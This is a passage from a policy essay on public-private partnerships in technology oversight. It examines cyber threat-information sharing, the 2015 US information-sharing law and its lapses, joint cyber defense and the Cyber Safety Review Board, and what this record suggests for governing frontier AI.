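# Public-private partnerships in AI governance: the record in cybersecurity and privacy, and what it suggests for frontier AI

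## What these partnerships are and why governments use them

A public-private partnership in oversight is a standing arrangement in which a government and the companies it oversees share the work of keeping a technology safe. The companies might report attacks on their systems to a common center, sit with officials on a board that investigates accidents, or draft security rules that an agency later adopts. Governments have used these partnerships in cybersecurity and privacy for years, and some are now building them for frontier AI. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a handful of companies make them.

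The term "public-private partnership" also has an older and more common meaning. The World Bank notes in its *PPP Reference Guide* (2021) that no single definition is accepted internationally. It defines a partnership as a long-term contract under which a private party provides a public asset or service, carries significant risk, and receives pay linked to performance. This definition covers a firm that builds a toll road and runs it for thirty years, but not a firm that helps write road safety rules.

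In AI policy, "public-private partnership" can also mean a joint project to build AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool money to build giant computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter program is a closer match for this idea than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory to which people often compare it, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would not want to share it with adversaries. The government would help build the AI in such a project, whereas in an oversight partnership it judges what somebody else has built, and Belfield treats regulation as a separate institution for that reason.

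### From self-regulation to direct regulation

Oversight arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and who punishes a company that does not.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies, alone or through a trade body | The companies, or an auditor they choose | The group itself, through expulsion or bad publicity; no public body can overrule it |
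| Co-regulation | Companies or a private body, with a public authority's approval | A private body under public supervision | The private body first, and the public authority if that fails |
| Direct regulation | A legislature or agency | The agency, or inspectors it appoints | The agency and the courts |

Real schemes seldom fit in one row. In *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, King, Cohen and colleagues (2026) include more models between the two ends of the spectrum, such as rules that fix a result and leave the method to the company. They find that governments increasingly blend the models, with public bodies keeping the power to set the goals while private actors choose the means and do much of the daily work under public oversight.

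Even when companies act in good faith, a self-regulatory body can discipline only its members. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they run, identifies three groups outside its reach: providers that never joined, organizations that run a model on their own machines, and anyone who modifies a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Self-regulatory bodies rely on reputation, contracts and peer pressure to enforce rules against their members.

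Ofcom's *Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016) sets out when self-regulation is enough, based on the regulator's experience with the British communications industry. Self-regulation is most likely to work when the industry as a whole wants the problem solved, can set clear objectives, and would naturally arrive at a solution that also suits the public. It is a poor choice when individual companies gain by staying out, or by joining and then ignoring the code. In those cases Ofcom would try co-regulation, and it keeps statute for problems that neither approach can handle. Co-regulation adds a legal backstop, a public power such as a fine or a ban that applies when the partnership fails. Ofcom expects the backstop to give companies enough reason to obey industry-led rules.

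By this measure, the newest American arrangement for frontier AI is near the self-regulatory end. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted it as a sign that the country would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also saw it as a path toward a self-regulatory standard, and mostly welcomed it. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Company-hired auditors make self-regulation more credible, but the arrangement becomes co-regulation only when a public authority can act on their findings.

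Large AI developers disagree about how they should be governed. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five of them. Anthropic asks for an agency that could block the release of a dangerous model. Google prefers an industry-funded body, supervised by government, to which developers would certify their own releases. Microsoft favored licenses in its 2023 statement. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing center and leaves open whether the center could stop a release. Meta, the furthest from direct regulation, rejects review before release but still proposes a kind of partnership, in which companies would lend the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

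### What each side has to trade

In nuclear technology, by contrast, the state began with almost everything it needed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a public commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of four technologies. Private parties had little part in the international controls that followed. Vermeer still concludes that dealings between public and private actors are unavoidable for the most consequential technologies, but his nuclear case suggests that how much the government needs a partner depends on who holds the knowledge and the equipment.

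Software and online service companies can have information and technical abilities that governments lack. Chachko's *Public-Private AI Governance Partnerships* describes how the large internet platforms built up their own security operations from 2016 onward and worked with governments against terrorism and foreign influence campaigns. The platforms could spot faults in their own products better than any agency could. They also saw threats in real time, knew which responses were technically possible, and moved faster than governments. Governments faced legal barriers too, particularly in the United States, where the constitution limits what officials may do on private networks. Working through a company also let a government avoid confronting a foreign state directly.

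Companies also needed governments. A platform's security team is small compared with a national intelligence service, and it lacks access to the information that spies and police have. A company may notice a cluster of odd accounts but have no way to learn that a foreign military unit runs them. Chachko lists government expertise and intelligence among the things companies cannot supply themselves.

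Partnerships can also give companies legal protection, which only the state can grant. A company that reports its own security breach may be giving evidence to people who will sue it, and competitors that meet to agree on common safety measures risk being accused of collusion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) addresses the risk of collusion charges in frontier AI. It proposes a legal duty to carry insurance, designed so that developers pool their risks and the shared insurer becomes the center of industry self-regulation. Government approval would shield their cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Developers would have a selfish reason to accept, since one careless firm could cause an accident that turns the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. This prediction relies on the history of a different industry, and the nuclear industry built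 its own regime only in reaction to events.

Anyone can read a government's laws, but a company decides how much of its information to share. Paech and Cohen's *Regulatory governance of the digital economy* lists this gap in knowledge between supervisors and firms first among six problems that financial regulation has in common with the digital economy. A voluntary partnership narrows the gap only as far as the company allows. Legal authority matters even when the government doesn't use it, because a company that expects a subpoena has more reason to answer a voluntary request.

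### Why closeness invites capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry consistently steers oversight toward its own interests and away from the public's. It does not require bribery or direct control of officials, who may sincerely come to see the problem as the companies do.

The first sentence follows the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School, whose definition Carpenter restated in ProMarket. The second draws on *Regulatory Capture* (Hempling 2014), which distinguishes capture from corruption and from the idea that regulators are robots carrying out an interest group's commands.

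The features that make a partnership useful also give industry ways to steer it. Officials who get their facts from a company tend to adopt its view of which facts matter. They also have a reason not to offend a company that can stop cooperating whenever it likes. The engineers best able to check the company's work may have worked there or may hope to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the commission that supervised railroads. He wrote that the older such a body grew, the more it would take the "business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that generations of scholars have cited this letter as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by an interested party. They warn against finding capture everywhere,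 and the same caution applies to partnerships, where close contact makes capture possible but does not prove it.

Exchanges about national security mostly happen in secret, so outsiders cannot tell who gave way to whom. Chachko also worries about cases where neither side has to give way because the government and the platforms want the same thing, and the people who lose are individual users whom a faulty system has flagged as dangerous. She still does not oppose partnerships. Companies and governments would deal with each other on security anyway, and she prefers a standing institution, which outsiders can at least try to make more transparent, to a series of private calls.

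### The five tasks

Suppose criminals find a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use to send patient files, and start stealing records. A partnership could take on any of five tasks.

Information sharing begins when the first hospital to notice the theft sends the technical traces to a center run by its industry, which warns other hospitals and the government. Next, the partners act jointly. The software maker releases a fix at the same hour as a public agency tells hospitals to install it and the police seize the criminals' servers. Some months later, a board of officials and company engineers investigates the failure, reconstructing how the flaw arose and why nobody caught it. An agency then brings software makers together to agree on how they should test such programs, and publishes the resulting standard. Finally, a government-approved private firm inspects each maker against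 that standard and certifies those that pass.

A single body may do several of these at once. Chachko describes a working group of platforms and US government agencies that met regularly before the 2020 elections to exchange analysis and best practices, as part of a wider effort to protect the vote.

Certifying software carries more risk than sharing security warnings. A hospital that receives a biased or incomplete warning still has its own security staff and can look elsewhere, while a patient who relies on a certificate usually has nothing else to go on. If software makers pay the certifier and can switch to a more lenient one, the certificate may mislead people who would have been more careful without it.

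### Why frontier AI raises the question

Frontier AI has few developers. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. Belfield, writing in September 2024, expected governance of the frontier to concern five to ten very large companies, because almost nobody else could pay for the training. Officials can meet with that many companies at once. His estimate assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power. If cheaper methods catch up, or if capable models with published weights spread widely, a partnership with the biggest developers will cover a shrinking share of the risk.

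Governments also use these partnerships for speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, contrasts capabilities that improve from month to month with major laws that take years to draft and apply. Several current rules, for instance, single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a trained model compute for longer on each question, so training computation is now a weaker sign of danger. A standing group of engineers and officials could revise such a threshold far sooner than a legislature could, if it had the authority.

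Companies also have most of the expertise, and only they have full access to their models. They keep models in-house that are more capable than the ones they sell, and independent researchers often lack the money and computing power to study training methods as companies can. Governments started with little capacity and are trying to catch up. The US Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

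Oversight is necessary because outsiders bear much of the risk. When someone uses an AI system to fabricate intimate images of a real person, the harm falls on the victim and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as an ordinary market failure, and competition makes it worse, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

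The case for self-regulation is mixed under Ofcom's conditions. Developers share a strong interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit them all, which favors self-regulation. But each developer also has an incentive to let the others be careful, and Ofcom would not rely on self-regulation in that situation. The early evidence on voluntary promises is thin but consistent with this concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier commitments unevenly. The usual remedy is a legal backstop, but in the United States, as Delo notes, no federal law yet requires AI developers to report even a safety incident to the government.

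## Sharing cyber threat information: industry centers and the 2015 US law

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting power grids, banks, telephone networks and other critical systems. Private companies owned most of these systems, and officials often learned of an attack only if the victim told them. The directive required officials to encourage the owners to set up a center that would collect reports of attacks, remove whatever identified the victim, and pass the rest to industry and government. It left the design to the companies, which built a separate center for each sector instead of a single national one. More than twenty of these Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) now operate.

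The financial industry opened its center, the Financial Services ISAC, in 1999. It is a nonprofit that its members govern. Banks, credit unions, insurers, brokerages and payment companies can join, and larger firms pay higher annual dues.

Suppose a clerk at a regional bank opens a fake invoice that installs a password-stealing program. The bank's security staff send the center the address the email came from, a digital fingerprint of the malicious file, and the address of the server that received the passwords. They can ask the center to withhold the bank's name. The center's analysts remove any other detail that would identify the bank, compare the report with other members' reports, and judge how serious the threat is. If three more banks received the same invoice that week, the analysts can warn of a campaign that none of the four could have recognized alone. The alert has a color code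 that shows how widely recipients may share it. Other banks load the addresses and the fingerprint into their filters, often automatically, and block the invoice before their own clerks open it.

In some sectors the industry center has better information than the government. The food and agriculture center recorded 167 ransomware incidents in 2023 and 295 in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* (2026), though part of that rise may come from better reporting. The Food and Drug Administration told federal auditors that food companies had no dedicated way to report a cyber incident to it. A 2021 law requires that agency and the Department of Agriculture to pass on threat information in real time, but neither was doing so, and both cited a lack of staff and money.

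### Why companies keep attacks to themselves

A report usually helps the firms that receive it more than the firm that sends it. In an example with invented values, two banks have each discovered an attack. When one bank reports its attack, the other gains 3 because it can block the same attack. The sender gains 1 because the center's analysts help with the cleanup, but loses 2 in legal and reputational risk.

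| What one bank does | Its result if the other bank reports | Its result if the other bank stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Reports at a cost of 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Reports at a cost of 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

When reporting costs 2, each bank does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both stay silent and get nothing. Each would gain 2 if both reported. If legal protection cuts the cost to 0.5, reporting becomes the better choice in either case, and both banks end up with 3.5. The protection can work without removing the whole risk, as long as it brings the cost below 1, the amount a bank gains from its own report.

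A center could also change the other numbers. If it sent alerts only to members that contribute, a bank that shares nothing would lose the 3 it now gets. Better analysis would raise the sender's own benefit. Anonymity lowers the sender's cost, but it also keeps members from seeing which of them never contribute.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, developed a fuller model with ISACs in mind, in which each firm also decides how much to spend on its own security. Sharing lets firms get the same protection for less money, so they all spend less, and overall security can rise or fall depending on how far the shared information makes up for the lower spending. Each firm also gains by using what the others send while breaking its own promise to share. They conclude that without some incentive to keep the promise, firms will free ride and invest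 too little. The result is mathematical and uses no data about real firms. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that legal protection is enough, because a firm that can share safely may still have no reason to send its best information.

Companies' lawyers take the legal risk of sharing threat information seriously. Mary Alexander Myers of the law firm Jones Day told Global Finance that a company should assume regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever it shares.

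### What the 2015 act protects

Congress tried to lower that risk with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015), which became law on December 18, 2015. The act is easily confused with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also called CISA, which runs the government's side of the exchange.

The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information that describes or identifies a threat, such as traces of someone probing a network for weaknesses, the method of an attack, or the flaw it exploits. A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or limits an attack. The bank's file fingerprint is an indicator, and a filter rule that blocks the file is a defensive measure.

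Sharing under the act is voluntary. Companies that share are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and competitors may exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law. The public cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators cannot use it in proceedings against the company, according to a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Companies that report to the government get the strongest protection if they use channels designated by the Department of Homeland Security.

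The public gives up some enforcement in this bargain. If a shared report reveals that a company neglected its security, an agency cannot use the report to punish the company, although it may use shared information when it writes new security rules. The act does not excuse the neglect itself, and customers can still sue a bank that loses their data. The act therefore reduces the legal risk of reporting but does not eliminate it.

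The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), a critique of the act and of newer federal plans, calls the legal obstacles a myth. It notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have held for over two decades that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information does not violate antitrust law, since sharing technical threat data is very different from exchanging prices. This is a good argument against the need for an antitrust exemption, but a weaker one against the rest of the act, because an agency's policy statement does not stop a private lawsuit and antitrust was never the only legal risk. The act also overrides privacy laws that had limited what an internet provider could give the government.

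Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the bill in 2015 largely because of that override. A company must review an indicator before sharing it and remove personal information not directly related to the threat. But this duty covers only information the company knows, at the time, to be about a specific person. Critics argued that this limit gave companies little reason to look closely. They also objected that the government would automatically pass reports to other agencies, including the military, and could use them to investigate some crimes unrelated to hacking.

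Supporters replied that sharing was voluntary, that most indicators are technical data such as server addresses, and that federal agencies would have to follow their own privacy guidelines. The official reviews give this reply some support. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the agency's policies met the act's requirements, including guidelines for removing irrelevant personal data. But suitable guidelines do not prove that little personal data gets through, and the auditors selected 34 indicators to examine from two years in which participants shared more than 11 million.

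### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The act also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way to receive threat information from outside the federal government. The department did this mainly through Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016. Participants' computers send indicators in a standard format to the system, which distributes them to other participants for free. The department's Office of Inspector General compiled the yearly figures from the agency's data.

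| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

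The inspector general first drew attention to the collapse in a September 2024 audit, which covered the years through 2022. The Record reported that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and the audit also found gaps in the information on the program's funding. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* highlighted the 93 percent drop in indicators between 2020 and 2022. Much of that drop occurred because a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing.

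The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It contributed more than 4 million items to each of the system's two largest collections, or 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Without those items, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million. The system cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants.

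The act's protections were in force throughout these years, so a change in legal risk cannot explain why two-thirds of the participants left. The more likely problem is that participants got too little useful information in return. The inspector general found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while participation was still growing (DHS OIG, 2022). An internet address that attackers used last month may be useless today, and a hospital can't tell from the address alone whether blocking it would cut off a supplier. The Internet Governance Project contends that many operators ignore the federal feeds because the feeds lack this kind of context.

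The participants still in the program who spoke to the auditors said they found the system useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants they approached gave feedback, and none of the 10 was a federal agency. These respondents are likely to be among the most satisfied users, because they stayed with a shrinking program and took the time to answer questions about it.

The system's decline is weaker evidence about the act as a whole. The act also protects companies that share with each other, through an ISAC or directly, and none of that information has to pass through the government's system. An ISAC with thousands of members counts as one participant in that system. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* describes groups of companies that might share among themselves and let their sector's organization submit information to the government. *Cybersecurity*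 (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, concluded that policies and actions under the act had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and nonfederal bodies. The act may well have helped companies share with each other while the government's system declined.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress set the act to expire after ten years. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, during a government shutdown, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to agency guidance cited in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Temporary extensions revived the act each time, and the latest ends on December 11, 2026. Companies may still share threat information after the act expires, but it no longer protects new activity.

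The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter, and so far they have had little visible effect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. His view counts for more because he wants Congress to renew the act and co-wrote the CNAS commentary calling for it. He did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more, which would be hard to detect because nobody records the reports that companies decide not to send.

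The two gaps were too short to show what permanent expiry would do. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections and already had contracts and habits in place. Daniel said that CISA was also sending out fewer alerts at the time, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money, so even a clear fall in sharing would have had more than one possible cause.

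Business groups expect worse from a long lapse. Thirty-five associations, from banking to water utilities, wrote to congressional leaders on November 1 that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the act provides, MeriTalk (2026) reported. They want Congress to keep Section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill, which would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The House passed the bill in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14. The stated reasons were military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, not cybersecurity.

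Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a standalone long-term renewal of the act. He wants an amendment that would bar officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, and he has objected to CISA's efforts to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the act with the agency. Peters has a reasonable point, because the act deals with technical threat data and gives nobody power over online posts. But Paul's concern about officials pressuring platforms in private is legitimate for public-private partnerships, and it resembles Chachko's worry about security cooperation that outsiders cannot see.

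Paul will lose the chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. That may help the act in the longer run, but it comes too late for the December deadline. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defense bill's own future uncertain. As of late November, Congress had not agreed on a renewal.

AI has given supporters of the act a new argument. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on November 20, reports that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks, and that several of the experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders. Better threat sharing is one of the 16 policy options it lists for policymakers, which are not recommendations. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools,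 and that the 2015 act predates generative AI.

It is unclear how much AI-related threat information the 2015 act's definitions cover. Stealing a bank's passwords plainly produces threat indicators. A distillation attack is a less clear case, because the attacker sends an AI model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on its answers, perhaps without breaking into anything. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add distillation attacks by name. The question already matters for federal policy because, Federal News Network reported, industry groups say the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, depends on the act's protections.

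### When reporting is compulsory

Congress took a different approach in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Covered organizations will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The requirement would apply to about 316,000 organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), including most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors. CISA will be able to issue subpoenas and refer companies that ignore them to the Justice Department.

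The 2022 act keeps some of the earlier protections for companies that share information. The public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, and agencies cannot use them as evidence in enforcement actions. That protection does not cover the incident itself or answers a company gives under subpoena, so a company that reports on time is better off than one that waits for an official demand.

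A legal duty to report would penalize either of the two banks for staying silent. If reporting costs 2, a bank that reports is 1 worse off than if it had stayed silent, so an expected penalty above 1 would make it report even without any legal protection. The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 10 and a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only 0.5, and the bank would still do better by hiding the attack.

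Compulsory reporting also leaves gaps that voluntary sharing can fill. If a bank blocks the fake invoice before anyone opens it, it has probably not suffered a substantial incident and would not have to report it to CISA, yet its warning could help the next bank avoid the same attack. Companies have 72 hours to report, but an attack can spread in minutes. The reports also go to the government, so other companies benefit only if CISA quickly turns them into warnings, which takes staff and money that Daniel says are in short supply.

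None of these duties applies yet. CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and sent the rule's text to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) links the delays to industry concerns about the rule's scope, cost and overlap with other requirements. A security executive who spoke to Infosecurity Magazine instead blamed the government shutdown and the agency's funding. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) projects that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the act.

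## Joint cyber defense and joint investigation of failures

A company that notices an attack often can't stop it alone. In August 2021 CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) so that companies and agencies could plan and carry out their response together. The FBI, the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command joined, as did companies including Microsoft and Google Cloud. In *Connecting the Dots to Drive Down Cyber Risk Together*, Jen Easterly (2022), then CISA's director, argued that older partnerships could no longer match the scale and pace of the threat.

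Companies join the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) voluntarily, and it cannot order them to do anything. It also works with non-member organizations, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*.

### The Log4j response

The first big test came four months later, with a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that other programs use to keep a record of events. Programmers had built it into a huge range of products. In late November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the volunteers who maintain Log4j. If an attacker typed a certain line of text into a login box, for example, and the program recorded it, Log4j might fetch the attacker's code and run it. The flaw became public around December 10, when many companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j.

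CISA turned to the collaborative, which gave it access to what 20 of the country's largest technology and security companies could see, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA's Easterly and Goldstein say Log4j response offers 'proof of concept'*. These companies had different views of the problem. A cloud provider can watch attackers scan thousands of customers at once, and a security firm can test whether a proposed defense works. Members could message each other directly on Slack instead of waiting for a formal meeting.

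CISA and its industry partners then published a web page of guidance for companies whose products contained Log4j and organizations that used those products. On December 17 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect vulnerable systems. CISA could not require private companies to follow the guidance. On December 22 CISA and agencies from allied countries, including Britain and New Zealand, issued a joint advisory, which Net Services Group (2021) reposted. By then the advice had to cover three related flaws instead of one.

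Witnesses at a congressional hearing in February 2022 said the collaborative sped up the response to Log4j and helped underfunded organizations as well as large businesses, according to FCW's *CISA's public-private cyber defense group helped speed Log4j mitigation, experts say* (2022). This is plausible, but it is hard to know how much time the collaborative saved. Security companies had strong commercial reasons to publish advice about Log4j anyway, and we can't observe how the response would have gone without the collaborative.

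Evidence about its later work is also weak, because most of what is public comes from CISA and the partners themselves. CISA's *Shaping the legacy of partnership between government and private sector globally*, written for the third anniversary, reports more than 340 industry partners, over 40 channels for collaboration, and partner contributions to the vast majority of the agency's advisories and guides. These figures measure activity, not how many attacks the partners prevented or shortened. Growth may also make sharing harder, because 20 companies can trust each other with a secret more easily than 340 can.

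The collaborative also needs government staff to run it. CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, people who had worked with the agency said that its coordination with industry had suffered badly and that organizations were turning to industry alliances and consultants instead. Many spoke anonymously, and they were judging CISA as a whole. In May 2026, acting director Nick Andersen still named the collaborative as a partnership he wanted to deepen. CISA has started hiring again, with more than 200 people added by late November and over 400 more expected, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

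### The council that let them talk in private

Agencies and companies discuss how to fight current attacks and plan for future ones, and in planning together, companies may start to advise officials on policy. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that give such advice to meet in public and release their papers. An agency that wants to close a meeting must normally give 15 days' notice, which is far too long to wait during an attack.

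In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) to get around this problem. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary exempt advisory bodies from the open-meeting law. In its founding notice, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), the department explained that it had refused many earlier requests to use this power, partly out of respect for open government. It used the power this time because companies kept withholding information and the law's existing exceptions were uncertain enough to invite lawsuits.

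In each sector the council covered, from banking to dams, a council of companies and trade groups met a matching council of federal, state and local agencies. The company members spoke for their industries, paid their own way and had no power to set policy. The department promised to announce scheduled meetings and publish agendas where security allowed, though it expected to close many meetings.

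The secrecy had a good reason, since publicly discussing how to disable a power grid would help attackers. But the exemption also covered policy advice, where secrecy makes capture hard to detect. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council was among the bodies that had urged the department to grant the exemption, and many of its members were executives of infrastructure companies.

DHS abolished the council and seven other advisory bodies in March 2025. In the termination notice, DHS claimed that the council had "fulfilled its purpose" (Friedman 2025, *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*). The other bodies included the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

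Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported experts' warnings that the decision would weaken intelligence sharing and make companies less willing to trust the government. Officials could still call a single company, because the open-meeting law applies to groups that give collective advice. But group discussions had lost their legal protection, and Cybersecurity Dive later reported that many meetings between agencies and infrastructure operators were effectively frozen.

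DHS announced the replacement about 16 months later, on July 1, 2026. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) has sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils. Its initial term is two years, which the secretary may extend under Section 871, the same provision that supported the old exemption (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). A future secretary could presumably end ANCHOR-CI as quickly as DHS ended its predecessor, so companies have reason to be careful about how much they invest in it.

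Some companies are also building their own forum, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which now has nearly 50 member firms in six sectors, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. An industry-run group is less exposed to a change of administration, but the government has less say over who takes part and what they discuss.

### A board to investigate failures

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major incidents after the emergency had passed and published what went wrong, much as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does after a plane crash. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and DHS announced it in February 2022.

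The board could have up to 20 members. DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) reserved seats for officials from the Defense and Justice Departments, DHS, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. Other members came from private companies, including cybersecurity firms and software suppliers. Like the infrastructure council, the board was exempt from the open-meeting law, but it was supposed to publish its conclusions whenever possible.

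Private members of the Cyber Safety Review Board worked under stricter rules than the companies on the infrastructure council. They served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and federal ethics law applied to them as temporary government employees. They had to disclose their finances and report possible conflicts of interest. Members had to withdraw from a case if their employer made the product under review or competed with the company that did. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that career ethics lawyers at DHS approved these decisions.

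The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to hand over documents and answer questions voluntarily. It could only recommend changes. The Biden administration asked Congress for a limited subpoena power that only the board's federal members could vote to use, but Congress did not grant it.

The board also could not choose its own cases. The president, the DHS secretary or the CISA director had to assign them. Biden's order had called for the board's first review to cover the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered federal networks through a software update, but the White House and DHS assigned it the Log4j vulnerability instead. The government was a victim of the SolarWinds hack and had failed to notice it, so the change spared it an awkward investigation, whether or not that was the reason.

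In the Log4j case the board reviewed, no company was obviously to blame, since volunteers maintained the software. The board concluded that the flaw would be endemic, meaning that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years. The evidence so far supports this, as the internet company Cloudflare reported in December 2023 that Log4j was still a top target for attackers. The joint response helped spread the fix quickly, but no partnership could make every company find and replace its old copies.

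The board's second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who broke into large companies and extorted them. One of their methods was the SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to the criminal's phone and then receives the victim's security codes. The board urged the Federal Communications Commission to act, and in November 2023 the commission adopted rules against these swaps, with its chairwoman saying it was following the board's recommendation. This is the clearest case of the board's advice becoming binding rules, and it happened because a separate agency already had the power to make them.

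### The Microsoft investigation

The third review, by contrast, examined one powerful company, Microsoft. When a person signs in to a Microsoft email account, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that grants access to the mailbox. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key so that its email service can recognize genuine ones. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's mailboxes.

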